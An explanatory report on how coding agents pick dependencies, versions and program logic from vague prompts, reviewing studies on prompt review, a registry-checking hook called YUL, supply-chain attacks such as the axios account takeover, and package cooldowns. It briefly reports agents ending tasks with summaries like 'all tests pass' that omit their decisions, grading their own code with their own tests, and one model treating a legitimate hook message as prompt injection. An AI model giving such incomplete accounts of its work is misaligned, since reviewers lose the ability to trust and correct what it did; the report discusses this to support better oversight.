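# How coding agents choose packages and program logic from plain-language prompts

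## From a request in plain language to an installed package

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a project, editing files, running commands and testing the result. Developers give it tasks in plain language. A task usually names a feature but leaves out most of the decisions needed to build it, including which third-party packages to use. A package is reusable code that someone else has published, and nearly all software projects contain some. Packages come from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and one command installs a package by name. An agent that builds a feature therefore also decides whose code to import into the product, and it writes the rest itself.

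*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) lists the decisions programmers have always had to make about dependencies: whether to use an external library at all, which one, which version, whether a library already in the project would do, and how to record the choice in the project's files. Coding agents now make the same decisions within minutes, as part of a larger job. An invented request, "add login to this web app", shows where each decision arises.

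### The loop and the program around it

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It supplies the tools, enforces permissions and runs the loop. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small research agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the harness assembles a context from standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a request for a tool, for instance to read a file or run the tests. The harness runs the tool, adds its output to the record and begins the next pass. It must resend the relevant history each time because the model retains nothing between calls. The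 loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete, or after a set number of passes.

Almost everything in this process depends on the model's judgment, but hooks do not. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run hooks before and after nearly every tool call. A hook that runs before an edit can block it. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the normal result and can try again. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) stress in *YUL* that a hook, unlike an instruction in the prompt, runs every time, whether or not the model would have thought of it.

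### Adding a login, step by step

Suppose the web app is written in JavaScript. The agent first lists the files, opens those that look relevant and finds out which framework the app uses. Many tools also load instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which hold guidance for the whole session. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that modern repositories are often too large for a model to take in at once, so the system retrieves only the parts that seem most relevant. An agent can therefore overlook a login helper that the project already contains, and the request does not tell it to look for one.

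Next the agent has to decide between a package and its own code. A login, for example, needs a safe way to store passwords. Programs store a hash, a value computed from the password that is hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. The bcrypt package computes such hashes, as do functions in the standard libraries of Python and Node.js, which need no extra package. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same prompts for a login system, without specifying how to hash the passwords. On a Python project, Claude Code installed bcrypt in all three runs. Codex, in all three of its runs, wrote its own hashing function around PBKDF2, an algorithm in Python's standard library. The study is small (twelve sessions on two starter projects), its publisher sells analyses of this kind, and it labels Codex's model GPT-5.4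 in one place and GPT-5.3 in another. Its results are not a reliable measure of how often agents make each choice, but both choices satisfied the same plain-language prompt.

Sharma and colleagues observed the same choice between adding a dependency and writing the code in a larger experiment. For each of 60 popular packages from six ecosystems, they generated a one-line feature request that didn't mention any dependency. Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5 worked through each request three times. In 34 of the 180 runs, it declared no dependency and wrote the feature itself. The npm tasks accounted for 21 of those 34 runs, although they made up only 30 of the 180.

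If the agent does import a package, it has to choose which one. It could import a complete authentication package, or import bcrypt and write the rest. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's study, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026). Amplifying's *Authentication* reports that on a project in Next.js, a JavaScript framework, Claude Code chose the package NextAuth.js in 91% of its answers about login. On a project in FastAPI, a Python framework, it chose to write the login itself every time. These figures come from 109 usable answers across all the projects, given by models from early 2026. The results had changed by the July 2026 edition, which used Claude Fable 5. Amplifying's *Better Auth* reports that custom code was still the most frequent answer in that edition, but with a share of only 20%.

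An agent that writes a login feature itself may still use packages. On the FastAPI project in Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code wrote the login routes but imported bcrypt for the hashing. An agent chooses between importing and writing code at every level of a feature, and it can choose differently each time. A model can also produce a package name that no registry contains (a package hallucination), and an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install it (slopsquatting).

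An agent commonly sets a package's version in one of two ways. It can run `npm install bcrypt`, and npm looks up the latest release and records it. Or it can type a version into the project's files, and that number may come from the model's memory, which includes nothing newer than its training data. A dependency is stale when its declaration does not resolve to the latest stable release. A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but it lacks the fixes in newer releases. Sharma and colleagues found a stale version in 29% of the Opus runs that declared a dependency, but in none of the nine such runs on npm tasks. All 30 runs on workflows for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, were stale, because GitHub Actions has no install command and the agent typed the version from memory. Stale versions are therefore a smaller worry for a login in a JavaScript app than across all tasks,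 as long as the agent uses the install command.

### What the installation changes

The command edits two files. The first is the manifest, which declares the packages that the project uses directly. In a JavaScript project it is `package.json`, and after the installation it might contain these lines (the version numbers here and below are illustrative):

```json
"dependencies": {
  "bcrypt": "^6.0.0",
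  "next": "^14.2.0"
}
```

The caret marks a range. It admits 6.0.0 and any later release below 7.0.0. The exact version stands in the second file, the lockfile, which npm generates and calls `package-lock.json`. A shortened excerpt:

```json
"node_modules/bcrypt": {
  "version": "6.0.0",
  "hasInstallScript": true,
  "dependencies": {
    "node-addon-api": "^8.3.0",
    "node-gyp-build": "^4.8.4"
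  }
},
"node_modules/node-addon-api": {
  "version": "8.5.0"
}
```

The developer asked for a login, and the agent requested bcrypt. Because bcrypt needs `node-addon-api` and `node-gyp-build`, the project now contains them too. These are transitive dependencies, and they can have dependencies of their own. Neither the developer nor the agent picked them by name, and the manifest does not list them. The difference between the manifest and the lockfile also matters for working out what a project runs. Sharma and colleagues read versions from the manifest, and they caution that a version range that allows the latest release can still lead to an older one, for instance because an existing lockfile pins it.

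The line `hasInstallScript` marks a package that contains an install script, which is code that runs on the developer's machine during installation, before the app has used the package. Until recently npm ran these scripts automatically for every package it installed, including transitive dependencies, and attackers made heavy use of this. Ong and Vikati recount that on 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package with roughly 83 million downloads a week, and published two versions that pulled in a remote access trojan through a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`. Asking for a well-known package by its correct name did not protect developers who installed either version.

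npm has since changed its default. From version 12, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, and the list of allowed packages goes into `package.json`. The new default affects the login example directly. As Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, explains on the blog of the security vendor Socket, npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and completes the installation. She names bcrypt among the packages that need approval. Without it the installation appears to succeed, and the failure comes later, when the app tries to load a module that nobody compiled. An agent that runs into this error can switch to another package or approve the script with a single command. Either way it settles one more matter that "add login" left open, and the second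 way gives a stranger's code permission to run.

Among other ecosystems, RubyGems still lets packages run code at install time, and PyPI does when a package comes as a source archive, according to a comparison on the practitioner's blog blog.stephane-robert.info. Go and Maven never allowed this.

Blocking install scripts reduces the risk from a bad package but does not remove it. After the installation, the agent normally runs the tests, which load the app, which in turn loads the package and runs its code. All this happens inside the agent's loop, before the developer sees the diff (the list of changed lines). OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, adds that many developers let their agents proceed without confirming each command, and that the agent then works with the developer's full permissions. Reading the diff can keep a bad package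 out of the product, but it cannot undo what the package has already done on the machine.

### Why passing tests and a summary do not reveal the choice

A reasonable test for the new feature creates a user, logs in with the right password and checks that a wrong one fails. Both bcrypt and PBKDF2 pass this test, but so would an outdated version of bcrypt or a second login package added to a project that already had one. Singla and colleagues point out that a dependency change can pass every test and still duplicate existing functionality, break a company's rules on versions or make later repairs harder. OWASP warns that passing every test gives no independent assurance if the agent wrote both the tests and the code.

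In nine of Ong and Vikati's twelve sessions, the finished app accepted a one-character password. In none of them did the agent add rate limiting, which slows down or blocks repeated login attempts. Four standard scanners for code and dependencies reported no issues in any session, and the researchers found the problems only by sending requests to the running app. They rightly add that many companies limit login attempts elsewhere, for example at a gateway in front of the app, so the missing limit isn't necessarily a flaw in a given system, though someone still has to know that the app lacks one.

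The last step is the agent's message to the developer. OpenAI notes that every turn in Codex ends with such a message, though the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the machine. For the invented request, the message might read "Added login with email and password; all tests pass." This would be true but would omit every decision described above. OWASP tells reviewers not to approve a change based on its description, because people who focus on the requested feature overlook edits to lockfiles and configuration. It calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding but gives no figures.

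### Four kinds of hidden choice

In this report, a hidden choice is one that nobody requested or explained. Anyone can still read it in the project's files: the package is in the manifest, the version in the lockfile and the hashing function in the source code. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the login one, in which a developer types "a todo app with auth" and receives a database, an authentication method and a deployment target, with no recorded rationale. A reviewer can see what the agent chose without knowing which alternatives it rejected, or whether it considered any.

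Hidden choices fall into four kinds, which call for different checks.

| Choice | What "add login" leaves open | Where the answer can be read |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to import at all | A package, the standard library, or code that the project already has | Manifest and source code |
| Which package | NextAuth.js, bcrypt or another | Manifest; lockfile for transitive dependencies |
| Which version | The latest release or an older one | Manifest for the range, lockfile for the exact version |
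| What the agent's own code does | Hashing method, password rules, limits on login attempts | Source code, unless the agent left something out |

The final entry in the table, a limit on login attempts, is harder to review than the others. If the agent leaves it out, no line in the diff shows the omission, so a reviewer has to think to check for it.

### Three views of the remedy

Researchers disagree about where to intervene. Konrad and colleagues want teams to review prompts as design documents and record the decisions that follow from them, because a prompt's wording can determine which components a system needs. Sharma and colleagues want the harness to check every declared package against the registry and block any that are stale or non-existent. Singla and colleagues want benchmarks to score the packages and versions that agents choose, because the usual benchmarks test only whether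 the code works.

A team could do all three, but the proposals rest on different assumptions about the problem. Reviewing prompts helps only to the extent that their wording, rather than the model's habits or the existing project, decides the choice. Enforced checks are worth the friction if written instructions fail too often to rely on. A registry can confirm that a package exists and identify its latest release, but it has no information about a hashing function that the agent wrote itself, so the value of registry checks depends on how much of the risk lies in packages rather than in the agent's own code. Benchmarks need an agreed answer to score against, and Singla and colleagues concede that there is rarely a single correct choice of dependency.

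## The case for reviewing prompts as design decisions

Reviewing prompts would catch a hidden choice earlier than the other two remedies, before the agent has written any code. Konrad and colleagues argue for it in a position paper accepted in 2026 by a workshop at ICSA, a software architecture conference. Their evidence is a survey of six coding tools and one small demonstration, so their case depends mostly on reasoning.

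### The argument

Konrad and colleagues use a standard textbook's definition of an architectural decision, which covers the choice of a framework, a database or an authentication method. Teams deliberate over such choices for days, while an agent makes several in seconds and leaves no record of its reasons. The agent also delivers them together, so a reviewer has no natural point at which to accept the database but question the framework.

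So far this is only a reason to read the agent's output more carefully. The case for reviewing prompts needs a further argument, which comes from products that themselves call a language model. A customer-service chatbot, for example, contains a prompt that it sends to a model whenever a customer writes. If that prompt tells the model it may call a function named `get_account()`, the product has to contain code that receives the model's request, runs the function and returns the result. That line of English therefore serves as an interface definition. Similarly, a prompt that demands an answer with certain named fields serves as a data contract, because other parts of the product will rely on those fields.

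Teams already review interface definitions and data contracts, since a mistake in one spreads to everything that depends on it. A sentence in a prompt that fixes the same things deserves the same review, even though it is in English. Catching a mistake at this stage also saves work, because deleting a sentence is easier than removing a database that the finished code relies on. The strongest form of this argument does not assume that agents choose badly, only that someone should review decisions of this size.

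Konrad and colleagues use the term "vibe architecting" for architecture that results from natural-language prompts instead of deliberate, recorded design. The name extends "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for building software by describing it in plain language. They worry most about agents that write prompts for other agents, because then no person reads the sentence that adds the component.

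The idea that prompts deserve the same care as code predates the work of Konrad and colleagues. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) argued that prompts hold a developer's intent and important design decisions, so teams should keep versions of them and link them to requirements and code. It included an exploratory survey of 74 software professionals. Other researchers had catalogued recurring prompt patterns or proposed a full life cycle of testing and deployment for prompts. Konrad and colleagues add a claim about the software around the prompt, which in their view earlier work had not examined. Links from prompts to design are still mostly missing in practice, and *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, lists tracing prompts to design decisions, code and tests as an open problem.

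### Five mechanisms

From their survey of tools, Konrad and colleagues derive five mechanisms by which agents settle a product's architecture.

Different models write structurally different code. The paper cites a finding by SonarSource, a company that sells code analysis, that each model has its own "coding personality". A developer who switches models in a menu may therefore change the product's structure unintentionally.

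A program's modules tend to follow the way a coding agent divides the work. Claude Code can hand individual files to sub-agents, and Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, can run agents in parallel copies of a project.

Hooks and instruction files can restrict what an agent does, but only if the developer sets them up. Otherwise, the agent defaults to whatever was common in its training data.

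Many tools scaffold a project from a template whose creator has already picked the framework, database, login method and hosting. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which build web apps from a description, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. Shared defaults let developers move easily between projects, but a flaw in one of these packages then exposes more products at once. Agents that generate a complete project from a single prompt go further and make every choice in one step.

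A coding tool chooses for the team how a product connects to outside services. Tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, produce systems that follow the standard. Older tools hard-code access to each service, which ties the product to the platform that generated it.

The list is plausible, and all of it applies to ordinary software as much as to chatbots, but it gives little support to prompt review. The model, the template and the defaults are all outside the prompt, so a reviewer who reads only the developer's request learns nothing about them. The case for reviewing prompts therefore depends on the couplings.

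### Six couplings

A prompt-architecture coupling is a feature of a prompt that forces the system built from it to include particular components. Konrad and colleagues found six. They took common prompt features and traced what each one needs to work, using the documentation of model providers and of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries for building on language models. They call a coupling contingent if better models could weaken it, and fundamental if it would persist however capable models became.

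| Coupling | Feature of the prompt | Components it forces in | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | A fixed format for the answer, such as JSON with named fields | Parser, validator, retry handler, fallback | Contingent |
| Dynamic few-shot | Worked examples picked afresh for each query | Embedding model, vector store, curator for the examples | Contingent |
| Function calling | A list of functions that the model may call | Router, argument validator, error handler, agent loop | Fundamental |
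| ReAct reasoning | Reasoning steps that alternate with tool calls | State machine, step validator, timeout handler | Fundamental |
| Retrieval (RAG) | An instruction to answer only from supplied documents | Document intake, splitter, embedding model, vector store, ranker | Contingent |
| Context reduction | A limit on the length of the input | Summarizer, filter, extractor | Contingent |

Structured output shows how a coupling works. JSON is a text format for data, and a program that reads JSON fails if the model adds a sentence before it or leaves out a field. So the product needs a parser to read the answer, a validator to check it for the expected fields, a handler that retries after a failure, and a fallback to return if the retries fail. Konrad and colleagues class the coupling as contingent because providers increasingly guarantee valid JSON, which makes some of this code unnecessary.

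In both the few-shot and retrieval couplings, the product needs an embedding model and a vector store to pick suitable examples or relevant passages when a customer asks a question. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the vector store finds the stored texts closest to the query. The product would need these components less if its model could take in all the examples at once. The authors qualify their label for retrieval because they expect ranking by relevance to stay valuable at scale even as models accept longer inputs. They also qualify it for context reduction, since cost and privacy remain reasons to shorten the input however much the model can hold.

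Of the six, function calling has the strongest case for being called fundamental, because however capable a model becomes, some other program still has to carry out its calls. The case for ReAct is weaker. Konrad and colleagues argue that alternating between reasoning and action will always be hard to unit test. They may well be right, but that does not show that the product needs a state machine. Valente's research agent alternates between the two with a short loop.

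Konrad and colleagues present all six as analytical constructs that nobody has validated empirically. In a note to their catalogue, they write that the effects multiply "super-linearly" when a system combines several couplings. This is more than they can support, since their research agenda lists the same question as open, at least for shared needs such as logging and authentication.

Another limit is that the couplings determine what kind of component a product needs but not which package to use. A validator, for example, could come from any of several packages, or the agent could write the check itself in a few lines.

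### Three chatbots

To illustrate the couplings, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code, with its default settings, build three versions of a customer-service chatbot, each independently of the others. All three chatbots called GPT-4o-mini at runtime. The first prompt gave a free-form task, answering product questions from a FAQ, and produced 141 lines of code in 2 files. The second required structured JSON and produced 472 lines in 4 files. The third declared three tools and produced 827 lines in 6 files, 5.9 times as much code as the first.

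The paper prints a one-line summary of each prompt and refers to a companion repository for the full text. It lists components but does not reproduce the manifests. Based on the summaries, the prompts' wording corresponds to the components as follows.

| Words in the prompt | What the chatbot contained | Did the words ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| "answer product questions from a FAQ" | FAQ loader, chat handler, plain call to the model | Yes |
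| "return structured JSON (intent, confidence, entities)" | Call in the model's JSON mode | Yes |
| "with schema validation" | A schema written with Zod | Validation yes, Zod no |
| None | Retries at growing intervals, fallback answer | No |
| "agent with tool access", followed by three function names | Tool registry, function calling, agent loop | Yes, apart from the loop's limit of ten rounds |
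| None | SQLite store | No, although `get_account()` implies that account data exists somewhere |
| None | Express, in all three chatbots | No |

The two third-party packages named are Zod and Express. Zod lets a JavaScript program declare the shape that data should have and reject anything else. The second chatbot needed a tool like this because it had to validate data, but the agent chose Zod in particular. Express is a web framework, which no summary mentions. It appeared three times despite changes in wording, which suggests that the agent uses it by default.

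SQLite is a database that keeps its data in a single file. The paper does not name the package the third chatbot uses to access it. Node.js has had a built-in SQLite module since 2024, so the database is evidence of a new component but not necessarily of a new import.

The retry handler and the fallback come closest to what Konrad and colleagues have in mind. Nobody asked for them, but they follow from the demand for a fixed format and change how the product fails. A customer may wait through several attempts and then receive a stock answer. Someone reading the prompt as a design document could have asked beforehand whether that was acceptable. Among other review practices, Konrad and colleagues suggest attaching an impact statement to such a prompt for this purpose.

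### How much of the growth the prompts requested

The three prompts in the demonstration set different tasks, so the results do not confirm the abstract's claim that "prompt wording alone produces structurally different systems for the same task". The third chatbot can look up a customer's account and hand the conversation to a human, while the first can only answer from a FAQ. A human programmer given these three specifications would also have written three systems of increasing size.

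Research on what prompts contain helps describe the difference. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) used Claude to classify 359 prompts from DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, and treats prompts as mixtures of what the software should do and how it should do it. In *The Prompt Triangle*, Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026) separate three components: functionality and quality, general solutions (guidance on architecture), and specific solutions (constraints on the implementation). Their paper is a study protocol with no results yet, but the distinction applies here. The first chatbot's prompt is nearly all functionality. The second adds a solution by requiring schema validation, and the third even names functions. The later prompts therefore contain more requirements and also prescribe more of the design.

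Konrad and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the demonstration in the body of the paper as illustration and "not experimental proof". They list as a threat to validity that the prompts encode architectural expectations to different degrees, and they recommend repeating the test with prompts that prescribe as little as possible.

They also acknowledge that they ran each prompt once, with one tool and one model. A single run is weak evidence of how much of a difference comes from the prompt. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) repeated runs with identical settings, including seven of Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that any one output is a sample from a wide distribution. Structure varied less with the newer Opus 4.7. The gap between 141 and 827 lines, with a similar difference in components, is unlikely to be pure chance.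 The gap between the second and third chatbots is narrower, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much of it comes from the prompt.

The objection that the developer requested the growth does not count against the claim that a prompt can specify a system's components. It is close to a restatement of that claim, because people who request components in a prompt are using the prompt as a specification. The objection is more damaging to a second claim, that a seemingly minor change of wording brings in infrastructure that nobody planned. The demonstration barely supports this claim, since one change added an output contract and the other added three tools, neither of which is minor. A summary on the lead author's website goes further than the paper and describes instructions that "covertly dictate the infrastructure". In the demonstration, "covertly" fits the retries and the fallback,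 and perhaps SQLite, but most of what the third chatbot gained was openly requested in its prompt.

A fair test of the second claim would keep the required functions the same, vary only the instructions around them and repeat every run. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, did this with an ordinary web application. He found that prompts changed the arrangement of the code much more than its amount, but only in one of the two designs tested.

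### What carries over to ordinary software

The coupling argument also leaves it unclear which prompt a team should review. Building a chatbot involves both the developer's request to the coding agent and the prompt that the finished product sends to its model. The couplings concern the second prompt, which usually sits in the source code, so it appears in the diff and a team can review it like any other interface. Konrad and colleagues' argument is sound for this prompt, and a team that builds on language models has good reason to follow their advice.

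An app with a login and no language model inside has only the first kind of prompt, and none of the six couplings applies to it. Something similar happens when "add login" implies that the app will store user accounts, or "let users reset their password by email" implies some way of sending email. But these are requirements, and developers have always had to work out which components a requirement calls for. The catalogue of couplings is not evidence about such requests. Their wording determines even less than it does in the chatbots, and as with Zod, it does not determine which package the agent chooses.

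The point that an agent has to settle whatever a request leaves open does carry over. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) illustrates it with tasks far smaller than a login. A request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius leaves open what should happen with a negative radius. "Return the n-th term" does not settle whether counting starts at zero or one. The model has to pick an answer, and nothing in the code shows that there was a choice. The paper also explains that better prompts cannot remove the problem altogether, because a requirement that settled every such question "would be the program".

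*Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing on the scale of real products. A small team used a language model to help build a platform on which organisations train shared assistants, and a question-answering system for academic documents. Early versions of the platform's code did not restrict database queries to the user's own project, so one project's members might have seen another's data. Slow jobs ran while the user waited, although the requirements called for background processing. Both products call a language model, but these faults could occur in any web application. The team concluded that isolation between projects, role checks and background processing were usually missing unless the prompt specified them.

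That supports reading a prompt for what it omits. For example, a reviewer who reads "add login" and asks what should happen after ten wrong passwords can add a line about limiting attempts. The support is modest because Shuvo and colleagues looked back over two systems they had built themselves and had no comparison group. They also report that they gave the model architectural constraints along with the functional requirements, and that the generated code rarely preserved those constraints. If so, even a complete prompt was often not enough.

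More detailed prompts have drawbacks too. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite controlled research in which agents' average test pass rate was 27 percentage points lower when a task came with more structural constraints, such as required layers. They also cite a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of architectural smells (signs of poor structure) after the projects adopted agents. This study gives a reason to doubt that unreviewed decisions have already caused widespread structural damage, but it does not refute Konrad and colleagues, because smell counts cannot show whether anyone reviewed a decision.

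A reviewer can make the choice of package explicit by writing it into the prompt, as in "Add login, using the authentication package we already have." This only works for choices that somebody thought of in advance, which rarely include a package's transitive dependencies or the version number an agent writes from memory.

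## The case for checking every package against the registry

Sharma and colleagues argue for using a hook, a program that can look up a package's version number when the agent writes it down, because a prompt can include only version numbers its writer has already thought of. They want agents to do what the Open Source Security Foundation's recommended prompt tells them, which is to "prefer the latest stable release", but they object that a model may follow that instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, whereas a hook applies the same rule every time.

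Bagmar and Saraf (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* after testing agents on projects whose setup instructions led to unsafe packages. A security prompt helped only with the kind of problem it named, while a program that checked each package before installation closed most of the gap. None of the four harnesses they tested included such a program.

Update bots such as Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot already check for outdated dependencies and open a pull request (a proposed change for the team to review) when they find one. But they check only after a developer has pushed the code. By then the agent has downloaded the old release, built the project with it and run the tests.

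### How YUL works

YUL is a small program that Claude Code runs as a hook. It also works with OpenCode, a harness that can run models such as DeepSeek's. Suppose the agent is about to save this `requirements.txt`, adapted from the paper's example:

```
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

The harness passes the content to YUL before anything reaches the disk. YUL extracts each dependency, asks the registry (here PyPI) for the latest stable release, and blocks the write because all three lines fail:

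- The first line pins an exact version older than the latest release of numpy, 2.5.4.
- The second line gives a range that excludes the latest release of pandas, 3.0.6.
- The third line names a package that PyPI does not contain.

YUL's message to the model gives version 2.5.4 for numpy and the range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` for pandas. YUL has no version for numpyfast, so the message requests a real package instead. The model tries again, YUL checks the new content the same way, and the harness saves the file only when every line passes.

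Agents also add packages with shell commands, which YUL reads before they run. It checks the version in `npm install react@19.3.1` but lets `npm install react` through, because npm fetches the latest release when no version is given.

According to its developers at KTH in Stockholm, an earlier version of YUL checked only new or changed dependencies with exact versions. The paper describes a check of every dependency in the manifest, which could make a small edit require much more work. The manifest in the login example contains `"next": "^14.2.0"`, and Next.js has long since moved past version 14. If an agent added bcrypt by editing the file, the check would block it because of Next.js, and the agent would have to upgrade the web framework to add a login. Running `npm install bcrypt` instead would avoid the problem.

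### What the experiment found

The 60 tasks that Claude Code worked through with Opus 5.5 cover the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems, and none of them mentions a dependency. Sharma and colleagues gave the same tasks to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did every task three times without YUL and three times with it, 720 runs in all. A run was valid if the agent declared the package the task was built around. These are the results without YUL:

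| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Where the version usually came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Memory |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | A lookup at Maven Central, or memory |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | `cargo add`; memory in the stale runs |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | `go get` |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | `uv add`, or an open-ended range |
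| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | `npm install` |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) | |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs, and Maven for 19 of DeepSeek's remaining 24. In the other four ecosystems together, Opus had 6 stale runs out of 86 and DeepSeek had 5 out of 79. The overall figures of 29% and 39% therefore depend on giving each ecosystem ten tasks. A developer who works mainly in JavaScript or Python would meet far fewer stale versions, while one who asks for GitHub workflows would meet them constantly. Outside GitHub Actions, Opus had exactly four stale runs in each of the three rounds, probably because the same few tasks kept failing, so the repeated runs add less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks would.

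In the GitHub Actions runs, both agents wrote references such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. The maintainers move the `v4` tag to each new release in the version 4 line, so a stale reference can still receive fixes. In June 2026 GitHub changed `actions/checkout` to stop it from fetching untrusted code in several commonly exploited situations, and backported the change to older versions. A workflow on one of those versions has this protection even though YUL would block it.

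npm and PyPI had no stale runs because the agents mostly left the version to `npm install` or its Python counterpart, `uv add`. In a few Python runs the agent typed a range beginning with `>=`, which Sharma and colleagues count as current because it admits the latest release. So the zeros say little about what the models know of these packages, and the npm figure rests on only nine runs and eight.

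In Maven, the result depended on whether the agent looked up the version before writing it. Opus queried Maven Central first in 24 of its 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. A lookup could still mislead, since DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index. In another run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a MySQL package, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Some of the outdated choices were reasonable. Both agents picked an old release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. Both usually picked an old Kotlin compiler for a project that had to run on Java 7. A rule requiring the latest release is wrong in such cases unless someone can grant an exception. The experiment would not have shown the harm from such a rule, because it scored version numbers, not whether the finished project worked.

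With YUL installed, Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 of 144 valid runs, and 39 of those 42 ended on the latest release. DeepSeek first wrote a stale version in 54 of 148 valid runs, and 52 of those 54 ended on the latest release. YUL's blocks did not obviously push agents into writing features themselves to avoid the check. Opus declared no dependency in 34 runs without YUL and 36 with it, and DeepSeek declared none in 40 runs without YUL and 31 with it.

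The five failures had three causes. In two Opus runs, the stale version was in a section of `Cargo.toml` that YUL does not read. In a third, Opus kept an older release for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a prompt injection (text planted by an attacker to steer the model), and in one of them it also rejected version 7 as nonexistent. DeepSeek flagged the message as a possible injection in 11 runs in total, though it often accepted the suggestion after checking, while Opus never flagged it. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat a hook's message as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode presents the same message as an unexplained tool error.

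A hook can therefore block a write on its own, but the model still has to write the correct version. The paper's repeated claim that YUL "guarantees" the absence of stale dependencies is too strong. YUL's developers can extend it to read more of `Cargo.toml`, but they cannot do the same for a file such as `setup.py`, which may build its dependency list by running Python code.

### What a current version number cannot establish

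Sharma and colleagues did not count how many of the stale versions in their experiment had known vulnerabilities. They cite 2015 research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, but this is an association across whole systems, and teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too. Bagmar and Saraf's narrower hook blocks releases with known vulnerabilities but accepts other old releases, so it would have allowed most compatibility choices. Sharma and colleagues report that it caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios, but it checks only install commands, so it would miss a version typed into a workflow file.

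A package's existence guarantees even less. YUL blocks a hallucinated name only until someone registers it. If an attacker does, the declaration passes, because the name now exists and its latest release is whatever the attacker last published. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that adds a second check for this case. After confirming that a package is on PyPI, it passes the package's metadata to a classifier, which looks for warning signs such as a missing maintainer or no link to a source repository. An attacker can avoid some of these signs by faking metadata, and an honest beginner's first package may show them.

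YUL also checks only the packages declared in the manifest. In the axios attack of March 2026, the trojan arrived through a transitive dependency, which affected projects did not need to list in their manifests.

The more serious problem is that an attacker could take over a trusted package and publish a malicious release as its newest version. YUL would then class the previous, safe release as stale, block it, and name the malicious one as the fix. The rule itself causes this, so a better parser would not help.

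### Newest release or a waiting period

Many package managers and update bots now offer a cooldown, which makes them ignore a release until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody will discover any attack before then. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's November 2025 case for cooldowns. Of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

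*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. Santos-Grueiro could not establish when the registry removed the remaining release. The median is longer than the one hour mentioned when pnpm, an alternative to npm, introduced its own cooldown. It is consistent with the August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, in which the malicious versions were online for four to five hours, long enough to take credentials from thousands of developers (Schneider, *Dependency cooldowns*).

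These figures somewhat overstate how well cooldowns work, because they cover only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) mentions the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, which an attacker planted after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. A backdoor of this kind may not be discovered within a week. Even so, attackers commonly use stolen credentials, and there is good evidence that cooldowns help against those attacks.

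Waiting also delays fixes. Sharma and colleagues object that cooldowns lengthen the time a project runs on a stale version. Most tools therefore exempt security updates. Dependabot, for example, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but still opens security updates at once. The exemption works only if someone has announced the vulnerability. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that in Maven, maintainers sometimes release a fix before the vulnerability becomes public. During that period nothing marks the release as urgent, so a tool would delay it like any other. The same study found that projects usually miss this early period anyway, because they update on a routine schedule.

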